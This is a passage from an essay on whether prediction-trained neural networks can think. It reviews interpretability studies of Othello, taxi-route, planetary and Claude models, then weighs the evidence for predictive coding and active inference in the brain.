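They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. A simple linear probe got about a fifth of the squares wrong. A more flexible one got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. A flexible probe can compute part of the board state itself, so the more important result comes from an experiment in which they altered the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour. They then compared the moves the network favoured with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases,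 the two sets differed by an average of 0.12 squares, down from 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach, which cannot have appeared in the network's training data.

The same year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why the linear probes had failed. The probes looked for black and white discs, but the network encodes whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which switches every turn. Linear probes trained to detect this read the board almost perfectly, and the researchers could change how the network represented a disc by adding a single direction to its activity. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found a similar representation of the board in a network trained on chess games in text notation, along with an estimate of the players' skill.

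Later work has raised doubts about how the Othello network represents the board. In a 2024 LessWrong post, a group that included Karvonen argued that the network works out the state of each square from many local rules, much like the bag of heuristics in arithmetic, rather than following the game move by move as a person would. Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that similar networks, when trained further to write out the whole board, often get discs wrong in ways that don't change which moves are legal. This suggests that such networks track the board mainly to the extent that it affects which moves are legal.

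These findings limit the claim but do not refute it. Training on prediction alone gave the network a *world model*, meaning an internal structure that tracks the state of the game and that the network uses to predict. The structure can also be wrong about particular squares, and all of this is good evidence that it has content. Stoljar and Zhang's claim that such a network has states only about tokens is harder to defend here, because the tokens name squares but not the colours of the discs on them. A critic can still say that the board exists only as a fact about the sequence of tokens. That is true of these games, because a computer generated them without a physical board.

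### Good predictions without a map or a law

In two other studies, Vafa and his colleagues found networks that predict very well but lack the structure a person would expect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on directions for New York taxi journeys, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of turns. The networks' next turns were almost always legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current junction at least 90% of the time.

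If a network has a map, it should produce the same options after any two routes that reach the same junction with the same destination. The networks often produced different ones. The researchers also forced the taxi to take detours. In a network trained on shortest routes, detours at 1% of turns cut the share of journeys that reached their destination by a valid route from nearly all to about two thirds. The street map that best fitted one network's routes contained streets that do not exist, some of which ran over other streets at impossible angles. The successful probe therefore gave too favourable a picture of what the networks had learned.

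A network trained on random drives still formed an inaccurate map, but it handled detours much better than one trained on shortest routes, presumably because random drives already pass through the places where a detour might lead.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues turned to planets. They trained a transformer to predict positions in millions of simulated solar systems, which all obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, and its predictions were almost perfect. To find out what it had learned, they designed an *inductive-bias probe*. Inductive bias is the tendency of a learner to extend a few examples in one way and not another. The probe works as follows:

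1. Choose the facts that the network ought to be tracking. For a solar system these are the planets' masses, positions and velocities, which together make up its state.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and work out its value for a small number of examples.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on those examples, and see what it predicts for new ones.
4. Repeat this with many invented quantities. If the network is organised around the state, it should give matching answers for two histories that end in the same state, and it should distinguish histories that end in different ones.

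This probe succeeds only if the network relies on the information when it learns something new, whereas an ordinary probe can succeed if the information is anywhere in the network's activity. The planetary network did poorly on this test. The researchers also trained it to predict the force on a planet, then searched for the simplest formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search instead returned a complicated formula with no physical meaning, and the formula differed for each sample of solar systems.

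Failing to learn Newton's law does not show that the network wasn't thinking. Johannes Kepler described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he was certainly thinking about planets. A planet that has traced part of an ellipse will trace the rest, so a network can predict the next position without representing any force, and the training loss did not reward it for doing more. The planetary network does lack generality. Someone who had worked out Newton's law could apply it to tides and cannonballs, but this network could not even apply what it had learned to the force on the same planet.

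Both networks were trained only to predict, and both were small by current standards. Together with the Othello network, they show that training on prediction can produce a usable model of whatever generates the data, but that nearly perfect prediction does not guarantee that a network has one.

### Steps and plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A network's representation of a board is content, but thinking also requires one state to lead to another for a reason. Lindsey and colleagues tested for this with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first have worked out that the state is Texas.

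Researchers studied how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave something that was not a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps.

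Gottlieb and colleagues suggested that language models think, if at all, only by association. The step from Dallas to Texas may well be association. But Texas is associated with cattle and oil as well as with Austin, so the next step must combine Texas with what the question asks for. A sceptic could call this looking something up under two headings, and for one short question that differs little from inference. It would be stronger evidence of inference if the model could combine such steps in long and unfamiliar sequences.

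Another experiment bears on Gareth Evans's requirement that a thinker be able to recombine concepts. The researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the relevant features were active in all three languages, and the researchers could change each part of the task separately. When they used features from English prompts to replace "opposite" with "synonym", or "small" with "hot", the model gave a suitable answer in whichever language it was using. Some edits had to be several times stronger than natural activity, so they are better evidence of how the model's circuits can respond than of how it normally works.

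The rhyming experiment tested whether the model plans ahead. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ends in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This is earlier than one would expect if the model chose each word only on reaching it. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed the ending to "habit", and changed the words leading up to it so that the line still made sense. The same edit had no effect at any other point in the line. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

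The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model had no plan in the rest or their method missed it. Still, the result partly answers Bachmann and Nagarajan's worry that next-token training leaves a model unable to prepare for what comes later. A plan to end on "rabbit" is a state about a word the model has not yet written, and it shapes the words leading up to "rabbit" because of what it is about. This meets the modest definition of thinking in a small way. As with addition, though, we can't tell how much of this ability Claude 3.5 Haiku got from prediction, because it also went through post-training. Printed verse would reward such planning during pre-training, since a model that has settled on the rhyme can predict the rest of the line better, but this argument isn't backed by a measurement.

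### A workspace for unspoken words

Most of these studies examine one kind of task at a time. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that many tasks share. They took the idea from *global workspace* theory, which holds that most of what the human brain does is automatic and takes place in specialised systems that work separately. According to the theory, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all those systems can use it, so a person can talk about it or reason with it.

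The *Jacobian lens* is a tool that finds, for each token in a model's vocabulary, the direction in the model's activity in which a small push most increases its tendency to produce that token now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Applied to a layer, the lens gives a short list of words the model is disposed to produce at some point, whether or not it ever does. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, although the model wrote only the answer.

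The researchers tested whether the model uses these words by swapping one for another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider". When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Over 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check whether the direction for "spider" simply contains a bit of "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. This worked only in later layers, so the model uses "spider" before it has the number.

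They also replaced "France" with another country in questions about its capital, its language and its continent. This tests Evans's requirement more directly, because one concept has to serve several purposes. With some replacements, such as China, all the answers changed to match. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

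The most informative experiment used passages in Spanish. The lens showed the word "Spanish" regardless of what the researchers asked about the passage. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Normal response | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give that language's word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
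| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

A probe for the language would have succeeded on every row, but the first three are the only ones where the model used what the probe reads. The model must rely on some other record of the language to continue in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between deliberate and automatic behaviour in people.

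In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active of these directions at every position in the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether reviews were positive. Its accuracy fell on questions that need an unspoken step, and was close to zero when they removed the directions across the widest range of layers. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

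Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who led the study of the adding network and now works at Google DeepMind, is persuaded that the models have some working memory of this kind. He reproduced the core results on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is less sure about the finer details and takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain.

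Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI could be conscious, agree that the models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and reason with. They doubt that the paper has shown that these form a single workspace. The representations might become available by separate mechanisms and have little influence on one another. The lens selects directions that affect later words, so their wide effects are not surprising. It also works one token at a time and can miss a concept such as "sheepdog" that has no token of its own.

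Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, call the finding a landmark but list several differences between the model and the brain. Activity in the brain circulates and sustains itself, while activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each token. Human working memory holds three or four items, while about 25 of the lens's directions are active at a time, though later analysis suggested that these make up only a handful of separate ideas. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, adds that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

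Whether to call this a workspace matters more for theories of consciousness than for the question of thinking. On the modest definition, the important result is that the models use an unspoken idea to reach an answer. The answer depends on what the idea is about, and changing the idea changes the answer to fit. This is evidence that the models' internal states have content and, more tentatively, that their steps respond to reasons. Even in the larger models, 30% of attempts fail, so either the lens captures the process only roughly or the models sometimes reach the answer by another route.

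The researchers in this study also compared a finished model with its base model, which partly addresses the problem of post-training. According to Butlin and colleagues, the base model already has something like the workspace, and post-training changes whose point of view appears in it. When the base model reads a user's message, the lens shows mostly facts about the user. In the finished model, it sometimes also shows how the assistant might react. If that is right, prediction produced the basic arrangement and later training added the assistant's point of view. However, the success rates for spiders and countries come from finished models, and the base model might not match them.

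## Does the brain think by minimising prediction error?

Supporters of prediction training often appeal to the brain. People think, so if the brain works by reducing prediction error, then reducing prediction error can produce thinking. The theory behind this argument began as an explanation of some puzzling cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sight, and was later extended to the whole mind. The argument depends on the extended theory, which has weaker evidence than the original.

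### Predictions go down and errors come up

Signals from the eyes pass through a series of areas in the visual cortex, and later areas respond to larger and more complex features than earlier ones. Nearly all of these areas also have connections running back the other way. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that the backward connections carry predictions. Their model, *predictive coding*, works in a cycle:

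1. A higher area holds an estimate of what is out there and sends down a prediction of the activity in the area below.
2. The lower area subtracts this prediction from its actual activity and sends the difference, the prediction error, back up.
3. The higher area shifts its estimate in the direction that shrinks the error and sends down a new prediction.
4. All the levels repeat this at the same time until the errors stop shrinking.

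Jiang and Rao (2021) describe the result as a hierarchical *generative model*. A generative model can produce the input that a given state of the world would cause, so the brain can work backwards from the input it receives to the state that probably caused it.

In *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, Bogacz (2017) gives the example of an animal judging the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. Food is usually size 3, and a piece reflects an amount of light equal to its size squared, plus or minus some noise. The animal therefore expects 9 units of light, but it receives 2. Going by the light alone, the size would be about 1.41, the square root of 2.

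The upper level holds the estimated size and the lower level receives the light. The estimate starts at 3 and changes by this rule:

change = step × [(3 − estimate) / V₁ + 2 × estimate × (2 − estimate²) / V₂]

The first part pulls the estimate towards the usual size, and the second pulls it towards a size that fits the light. V₁ and V₂ are variances, which measure how much food sizes and light readings normally vary. Both are 1 here. A step of 0.01 gives the following numbers.

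| Updates | Estimated size | Predicted light | Error in light | Distance from usual size | Total of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 9.00 | −7.00 | 0.00 | 49.00 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 6.66 | −4.66 | 0.42 | 21.86 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 3.95 | −1.95 | 1.01 | 4.82 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 3.08 | −1.08 | 1.24 | 2.72 |
| Settled | 1.57 | 2.46 | −0.46 | 1.43 | 2.26 |

Some error remains at the end. An estimate of 1.41 would remove the error in the light but be further from the usual size, and the total would rise to 2.51. The settled value is also the most probable size according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining evidence with prior expectations. The animal reaches it by making small corrections that need only addition and multiplication, without applying the theorem.

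The variances determine how much weight each source gets. If the light were ten times as variable, perhaps at dusk, the estimate would settle at about 2.07, closer to what the animal expected. The animal can learn after each meal by moving its idea of the usual size slightly towards the size it just estimated. With a learning rate of 0.1, the usual size would fall from 3 to 2.86.

Rao and Ballard wanted to explain cells that respond strongly to a short line but stop responding when the line gets longer. In photographs of natural scenes, a line that crosses a small patch usually continues on either side. A higher brain area that receives input from the surroundings can therefore predict the middle of a long line better than it can predict a short line. If the cells signal prediction errors, they should respond mainly to the short line. Rao and Ballard trained a small simulated network on patches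 of natural photographs, and 28 of its 32 error units responded this way. When they removed the predictions from the higher level, only five still did. They accepted that inhibition between neighbouring cells in the same area could produce some of the same effects, so the simulation shows only that predictive coding could explain the cells.

### How this differs from training a language model

A language model reduces prediction error only during training, whereas the brain, according to predictive coding, reduces it in two ways. Neural activity changes within a fraction of a second to fit the present input, as the estimated size did in the example. Connections between neurons change slowly, over many inputs, as the usual size did, and only this slower process resembles pre-training.

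"Prediction" also means different things in language models and in predictive coding. A language model predicts what comes next. Rao and Ballard ran their simulations on still images, so the upper level predicted what the lower level was already signalling. Later versions of predictive coding add prediction over time, but a brain could do one kind of prediction without the other. So evidence that people anticipate the next word is not necessarily evidence for predictive coding.

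The two also learn differently. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that lead from the sight of the river to the sound of water. Some of these also lead to the smell of salmon, so the bear would expect that smell less next time, even though it had predicted it correctly.

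In a predictive coding network, activity settles before any connection changes. The units that serve both predictions become less active because there was no sound. The network then under-predicts the smell, so it strengthens the connection to the smell. In simulations, Song and colleagues found that such networks learned with less interference than ones trained by backpropagation, and did better at tasks such as learning from one example at a time. If brains learn like this, it might help explain why people need far fewer examples than artificial networks do, but it would not show that systems that need more examples cannot think.

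### From vision to the whole mind

The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended Rao and Ballard's model to cover the reliability of each signal. He later argued that living things in general act to keep a quantity called free energy low. In the food example, with the variances fixed, lowering free energy is equivalent to lowering the total in the last column of the table. The philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark have defended the wider theory of *predictive processing*, according to which perception, action and cognition all work by reducing prediction error. On this theory, an animal can also reduce error by acting to make its input fit the prediction.

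They extend their account of perception to thinking in three steps. First, they argue that no sharp line separates perceiving from believing, because both consist of estimates that the brain revises in response to errors. Second, they attribute the apparent difference to position in the hierarchy, where low levels track small, fast-changing features such as edges, and high levels track larger, more lasting patterns such as a friend's habits. Third, they explain thoughts about absent things as simulation, in which the brain runs its generative model with less influence from the senses, so that someone can picture tomorrow's dinner while looking at a bus.

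The theory's account of conceptual thought matters most for whether error reduction can produce thinking, and it is the least developed part. Planning a surprise party, unlike seeing a cup, takes a chain of thoughts about what other people believe, and most of those thoughts have nothing to do with current sensory input. Rappe (2022), in *Predictive minds can think*, defends the theory but agrees that its supporters have done less work on conceptual thought than on consciousness.

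### Williams on electrons and elephants

In 2018 the philosopher Daniel Williams argued that predictive processing, as its supporters described it, could not account for conceptual thought. He objected to the particular kind of model they say the brain uses, not to the general idea that brains reduce error.

Part of his argument concerns *generality*, people's ability to think about things of any size, speed or degree of abstraction. If beliefs belong to the high levels, and high levels represent large and lasting patterns, people should not be able to have beliefs about electrons. Patients who wrongly believe that tiny parasites have infested their skin would be equally hard to explain. People can think about the number 3, which has no size and causes no sensations, so it is unclear how a brain could come to represent it just by predicting its input. They also combine ideas from every level,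 for example when they wonder how the laws of physics would have to change for an elephant to outrun light. In the hierarchy, each level affects distant levels only through the ones in between, which seems too restrictive for thoughts like this.

The other part concerns *compositionality*, which means that the content of a thought depends on its concepts and how they fit together. "Ben loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ben" contain the same concepts in different arrangements. Williams argued that thought is at least as expressive as first-order logic, which can describe objects, their relations, and what is true of all or some of them. He described the brain's models in predictive processing as networks of variables linked by probabilities. In his view, these networks are only as expressive as propositional logic, which treats each fact as a single unit with no internal structure.

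A hundred people of different heights illustrate the difference. First-order logic can state in one rule that if *x* is taller than *y* and *y* is taller than *z*, then *x* is taller than *z*. Propositional logic treats "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Cem" as separate units with no parts in common, so it needs a separate rule for every ordered set of three people. That makes 970,200 rules, none of which covers a new arrival. A person who understands the idea can apply it immediately to someone they have never heard of.

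Williams considered two ways supporters could respond, and thought both were worth exploring but had drawbacks. One is to keep the claim that the brain minimises prediction error but drop the hierarchical model. Some psychologists already describe thought with probabilistic programs, which combine probability with the structure of a programming language. But without an account of how the brain reduces error, the claim that it does so explains very little about any particular thought.

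Supporters could instead argue that the brain might have only the simple hierarchy, and that people might get structured thought from learning to use sentences. Williams pointed out that young children seem to have structured ideas about objects and other minds before they can talk, and that learning a language may itself require a mind that can represent what sentences express. Supporters would also have to explain how a brain takes on the structure of a language. If learning to speak changes the kind of model the brain uses, they have abandoned the claim that the brain has only the simple hierarchy.

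### Does thought only seem to have parts?

Rappe replies that Williams relied on how thought appears to us, which may be a poor guide to how it works. Much conscious thought takes the form of inner speech, so it seems to consist of words in order. But people have little access to the processes behind their thoughts. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers show participants their questionnaire answers reversed, and some participants then defend views they had rejected. Compositionality may therefore be what Rappe calls a surface property, one that thoughts have by the time we notice or express them.

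Rappe distinguishes two kinds of compositionality. A sentence has *concatenative* compositionality because its words follow one another in time or space. A musical chord played as a single complex tone has only *functional* compositionality. It contains several pure tones, which a scientific instrument can separate, but they all sound at the same time. Rappe argues that thought may have parts only in this second sense, and that this is enough to explain why someone who can think that Bob loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Bob.

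In her proposal, the brain has one hierarchy for perception and concepts and another for language, linked by sideways connections. Both work by reducing prediction error. When someone thinks that a cat is on the mat, the first hierarchy settles on an estimate of the situation. Parts of this estimate activate the words "cat", "mat" and "on", while the language hierarchy supplies "a" and "the" and puts the words in order. The result has the structure of a sentence, though nothing in the first hierarchy had to be arranged like one. This differs from crediting language alone because the language hierarchy also works by prediction.

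On generality, Rappe replies that a high level can represent small things as parts of a larger scene. All levels update at once, so a high level can also keep up with fast changes. She thinks concepts are thin summaries that the brain assembles as needed. To avoid stepping on a cat, for instance, you need to know its rough size and how it tends to move, but not its eye colour. This is a good answer to the problem about electrons and parasites, but it is less clear how it helps with the number 3, because a summary of things someone has perceived is still tied to perception.

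Rappe's reply to the argument about compositionality is incomplete. Williams did not have to rely on how thoughts feel, because people draw correct conclusions about the heights of strangers, and a theory of thinking has to explain how. Thoughts having parts in the functional sense might explain it, but Rappe would have to show that the predictive hierarchy produces parts that combine correctly in new cases. She sketches how it might handle negation, by suppressing the representation of the positive statement, and vague words such as "few" and "many". For "all" and "every", which are central to first-order logic, she refers to a provisional account by Alex Kiefer.

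When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another inside a language model, several answers could change at once. At that point, the model holds patterns added together in one long vector, much like the tones in a chord, rather than a sentence-like row of symbols. This suggests that functional parts can do some of what Williams had in mind. However, such swaps often failed, and language models lack the hierarchy that predictive processing describes.

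### A theory that can fit anything

Piotr Litwin and Marcin Miłkowski made a different objection in *Unification by Fiat* (2020), arguing that predictive processing does not provide the unified theory its supporters claim. Researchers build one model for hallucinations and another for reaching movements, and the models share a vocabulary but few specific assumptions about how the brain works. Describing a new phenomenon in terms of predictions and errors can therefore be mistaken for explaining it.

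The food example shows how easily such a model can be made to fit. Suppose an experiment finds that the animal acts as if the food were of size 2.07, instead of the 1.57 the model predicted. The researcher can say that the animal treats the light as ten times less reliable than the model assumed. By choosing the right variance, the researcher can get any estimate between 1.41 and 3. A theory that can fit all of these results after the fact has not predicted any of them. Similarly, if brain activity falls when something is expected, a supporter can say that the prediction cancelled the input, and if activity rises, the supporter can say that attention made the signal count for more.

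Some versions of the theory can still be tested. If the researcher measures how noisy the animal's light sensor is, the variance is no longer free, and the model has to get the estimate right. Rao and Ballard's model also makes specific predictions, that signals going up the hierarchy carry errors and that blocking the backward connections should restore certain responses. The objection is strongest against the general claim that the brain minimises prediction error in some way. Keeping only that claim was one of the ways out that Williams described for supporters, so the objection makes that option less attractive.

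### Language models and brain recordings

Some of the best-known evidence that brains predict comes from comparing them with language models. Researchers record people's brain activity while they listen to a story, and run the same words through a model. They then fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity, and test it on parts of the recording that weren't used to fit it. *Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity* (2022) calls the correlation between the predicted and actual signals a "brain score", and reports that among 101 listeners this score correlated with how well they had understood the stories.

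In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models in this way. The models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match brain activity better. In some datasets, the best models accounted for nearly all the variation that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language. They also found that a model's architecture contributed substantially to the match. Some models matched the brain fairly well before any training, when their weights were random, so that part of the match cannot come from having learned to predict.

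In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of prediction before each word arrived. They first gave 50 people the transcript of a 30-minute podcast, showing ten words at a time, and asked them to guess the next one. On average, 28% of people guessed a word correctly, while always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. People tended to guess a word more often when GPT-2 gave it a higher probability (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect). For example, after a passage about a man who throws down cookies in front of his camera, both the people and GPT-2 predicted "monkeys" as the next word.

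People can guess upcoming words when asked. To find out whether the brain also does this without being asked, Goldstein and colleagues played the podcast to nine patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes placed directly on or in the brain and were told only to listen. The researchers represented each of the 5,113 words by a vector that reflects its typical meaning, and tried to predict the activity at each electrode from this vector. The vectors reliably helped predict the activity at 160 electrodes. The predictions were most accurate for activity 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but they were better than chance for activity up to 800 milliseconds before it began. When people expected the wrong word, the activity beforehand matched the word they expected, and the activity afterwards matched the word they heard.

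But words in a story are not independent. "York" often follows "New", for example, so even if the brain only responds to "New", its activity will still be related to the vector for "York". A researcher could then find information about "York" in the brain before anyone has said it, even though the brain has predicted nothing. Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the information in the previous word's vector, and the effect remained.

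Ines Schönmann and colleagues argued in 2025 that such corrections are not enough. They found the same apparent signs of prediction when they replaced the brain recordings with properties of the speech itself, such as its sound, which cannot predict anything. Words are also connected to words much further back than the one just before them. The result about wrongly expected words may have the same weakness, because listeners base their expectations on the preceding words. The recordings are still compatible with prediction, and it would be surprising if listeners did not predict at all, but signals before a word begins are much weaker evidence of prediction than they first seemed.

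Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth questioned the other main finding in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024). They found that skill at predicting the next word was neither the only nor the best explanation for why some representations match the brain. Within a single language model, the layers that were best for predicting the next word matched the brain less well than earlier layers. They suggest that language models match the brain because learning to predict teaches them many features of language, such as grammar and topic, that any system that understands language would need. A brain could acquire those features without learning to predict.

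This explanation also fits more recent work. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023) found that GPT-2's activity matches brain activity in 304 listeners across many areas, and that adding information about words further ahead improves the match. The improvement could reflect longer-range prediction or another effect of the connections between words. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) reports that successive layers of a language model correspond to successive moments in the brain's response. Both results could hold even if the brain did not learn language by minimising prediction error.

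Almost all of this research is about understanding speech. Rappe cites evidence from brain scans and patients that many kinds of thinking use different brain regions from language and do not depend on it. So even if a language model perfectly matched the activity in a listener's language areas, we would learn little about how that person plans a journey or solves an equation.

### Tests in the cortex itself

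More direct tests look for prediction errors in single cells. In 2012 a group led by Georg Keller put mice on a ball in front of a screen showing a scene that moved as they ran. When the researchers briefly stopped the scene while a mouse was still running, some cells in its visual cortex fired strongly. Those cells seemed to respond to a mismatch between what the mouse saw and what it should have seen given its movement, as predictive coding would suggest.

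In many other experiments, surprising stimuli are usually also new, and cells respond less to a stimulus when it is repeated. A strong response to a different stimulus may therefore come from cells that have not yet adapted to it, rather than from surprise. Researchers can separate the effects of surprise and change with sequences of four images. If an animal has seen A, A, A, B many times, it fully expects the B, even though B differs from the images before it. If the sequence occasionally ends in a fourth A, that image is a surprise even though it is a repeat. Predictive coding implies that the surprising A should produce an error signal and the expected B should not.

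In a 2024 preprint, Jacob Westerberg and colleagues reported recordings from many areas of the cortex in mice and monkeys shown sequences of this kind. The early visual areas responded to the expected B, because it differed from the As before it, but showed little sign of a surprise response to the fourth A. Surprise responses appeared mainly in higher areas. André Bastos, who worked on the study, suggested in a 2025 review with two colleagues that prediction may be a more cognitive process than the standard theory assumes, carried out mainly by higher areas.

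This is evidence against the claim that every level of the cortex sends errors to the next. It does not rule out that brains make predictions, since the higher areas did register the surprise. Supporters can reply that a mouse or monkey passively watching images may have no reason to predict them in detail, although this again makes the theory harder to test. On present evidence, brains predict and respond to some errors. It is uncertain whether reducing error is the cortex's main function, and much more uncertain whether people think by reducing error.

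### What a predictive brain would imply for artificial networks

If the broad theory is true, minimising prediction error can amount to thinking, because in people it does. That would answer critics who object to prediction as such and say it can only ever be calculation in the narrow sense. It would not answer Bender and Koller, who think a text-only network lacks contact with the things words refer to. A brain has that contact through the signals that things like cups and bears cause in the eyes and ears, whether or not it processes those signals by reducing prediction error.

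Even if the brain thinks by minimising prediction error, it wouldn't follow that every system that does so thinks. Some fish have brain circuits that subtract the sensory input they expect from the input they receive, which is a simple form of the same process. If this were enough for thinking, the animal that judges its food by one number would think too. Supporters of the theory must therefore say what else the human brain has that lets it think, such as a rich enough model or concepts that combine freely. A language model would need this too, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has it, because the theory of the brain can't settle that.

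The fact that language models do not reduce error while answering also does not show that they cannot think, although some people draw that conclusion. Song and colleagues point out that a predictive coding network, given an input and left to settle, produces the same output that an ordinary network with corresponding weights produces in a single pass. Similarly, an ordinary network could learn to go straight from a light reading of 2 to a size of 1.57. If it had only stored that pair of numbers, it would not be weighing anything. But if it combined the light with the usual size in a way that also worked for other readings and other expectations, it would be hard to say why it should matter that it made no corrections along the way.

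Even if the theory is false and people think by some other process, gradient descent on prediction error might still produce that process in a network, or a different one that also counts as thinking. Nobody has shown that a system must learn as people do in order to think.

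## Does a predictor have to act on the world in order to think?

Karl Friston and Andy Clark, two leading supporters of the theory that brains reduce prediction error, doubt that language models understand what they write. According to *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which both men co-wrote, brains and generative AI systems both use generative models but acquire them differently. An animal has to predict how its own actions will change what it senses, and control those changes to stay alive, so its actions keep testing its model. Generative AI learns passively from existing data. The paper argues that intervening on the world gives an animal a foundation that is "essential to the development of genuine understanding".

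In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) uses his cat to illustrate the difference between correlation and causation. Seeing the cat goes with seeing his furniture, but neither causes the other. Treading on the cat's tail, however, causes wailing and scratching. An animal that acts needs to know the difference. Clark thinks text contains at best a "verbal fossil trail" of the effects of people's actions.

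Observation alone often can't distinguish causes from correlations. Suppose a red lamp and a blue lamp always go on and off together. The red lamp may control the blue one, the blue may control the red, or a hidden switch may control both. A record of when the lamps were on fits all three possibilities. If someone forces the red lamp on while both are off and the blue one lights up, they know that the red lamp controls the blue.

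Clark concludes that a language model cannot test and improve its own model of the world, because it does not act on the world. He also thinks it is plausible that only acting on the world anchors knowledge to the things it describes. This requirement is stricter than the one in Bender and Koller's octopus argument, because pictures of bears would not meet it. But people can think about Aristotle or the Sun without having acted on either.

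Supporters can answer that such thoughts build on simpler ones that do come from acting. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, suggest that conceptual thought partly reuses brain circuits for navigation. In one experiment they describe, rats held down a lever while a tone changed pitch, and let go at a target pitch. Cells of the kind that fire at particular places in a room also fired at particular pitches. Such reuse may explain how thinking developed in animals, though another kind of system might develop it differently. Some activity in these circuits appears before an animal has explored anywhere, so even animals do not get all of this structure from their own actions.

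### Active inference and the dark room

*Active inference* is the part of Friston's theory that deals with action. An animal can reduce the mismatch between its model and the world by changing either one. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can accept that the room is cold or put on a coat.

A well-known objection is that if an animal's only aim were to keep prediction errors small, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing would happen and its predictions would never fail. Real animals go out and look for food instead.

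In 2012 Friston, Christopher Thornton and Clark gave what is now the standard answer. Each species has evolved expectations about the states it will be in, and for most animals these include being fed and moving around. An animal that stays in the dark room gets hungrier, which violates its expectation of being fed. A species that evolved in dark places would expect darkness and stay.

Later versions of the theory say that an animal chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*, which has two parts:

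expected free energy = expected mismatch with preferred outcomes − expected information gain

The mismatch for an outcome is −log(p), where p is the outcome's probability under the animal's built-in expectations. This is the same formula as a language model's loss. Information gain measures how much the animal expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. Suppose a hungry animal in a dark room thinks there is a 50% chance of food behind the door, and would eat any food it found there. Under its built-in expectations, the probability of being fed is 90%.

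| Quantity | Stay in the room | Go through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise, given an accurate forecast | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected mismatch with being fed | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | 2.30 | 0.51 |

An animal that minimised only the surprise in the first row would stay in the room, whereas one that minimised expected free energy would go through the door. Even if it had no preference between eating and hunger, it would go to learn what was there, but it would then have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Random static on a screen is impossible to predict, but watching it provides no information gain because it reveals nothing about a hidden state.

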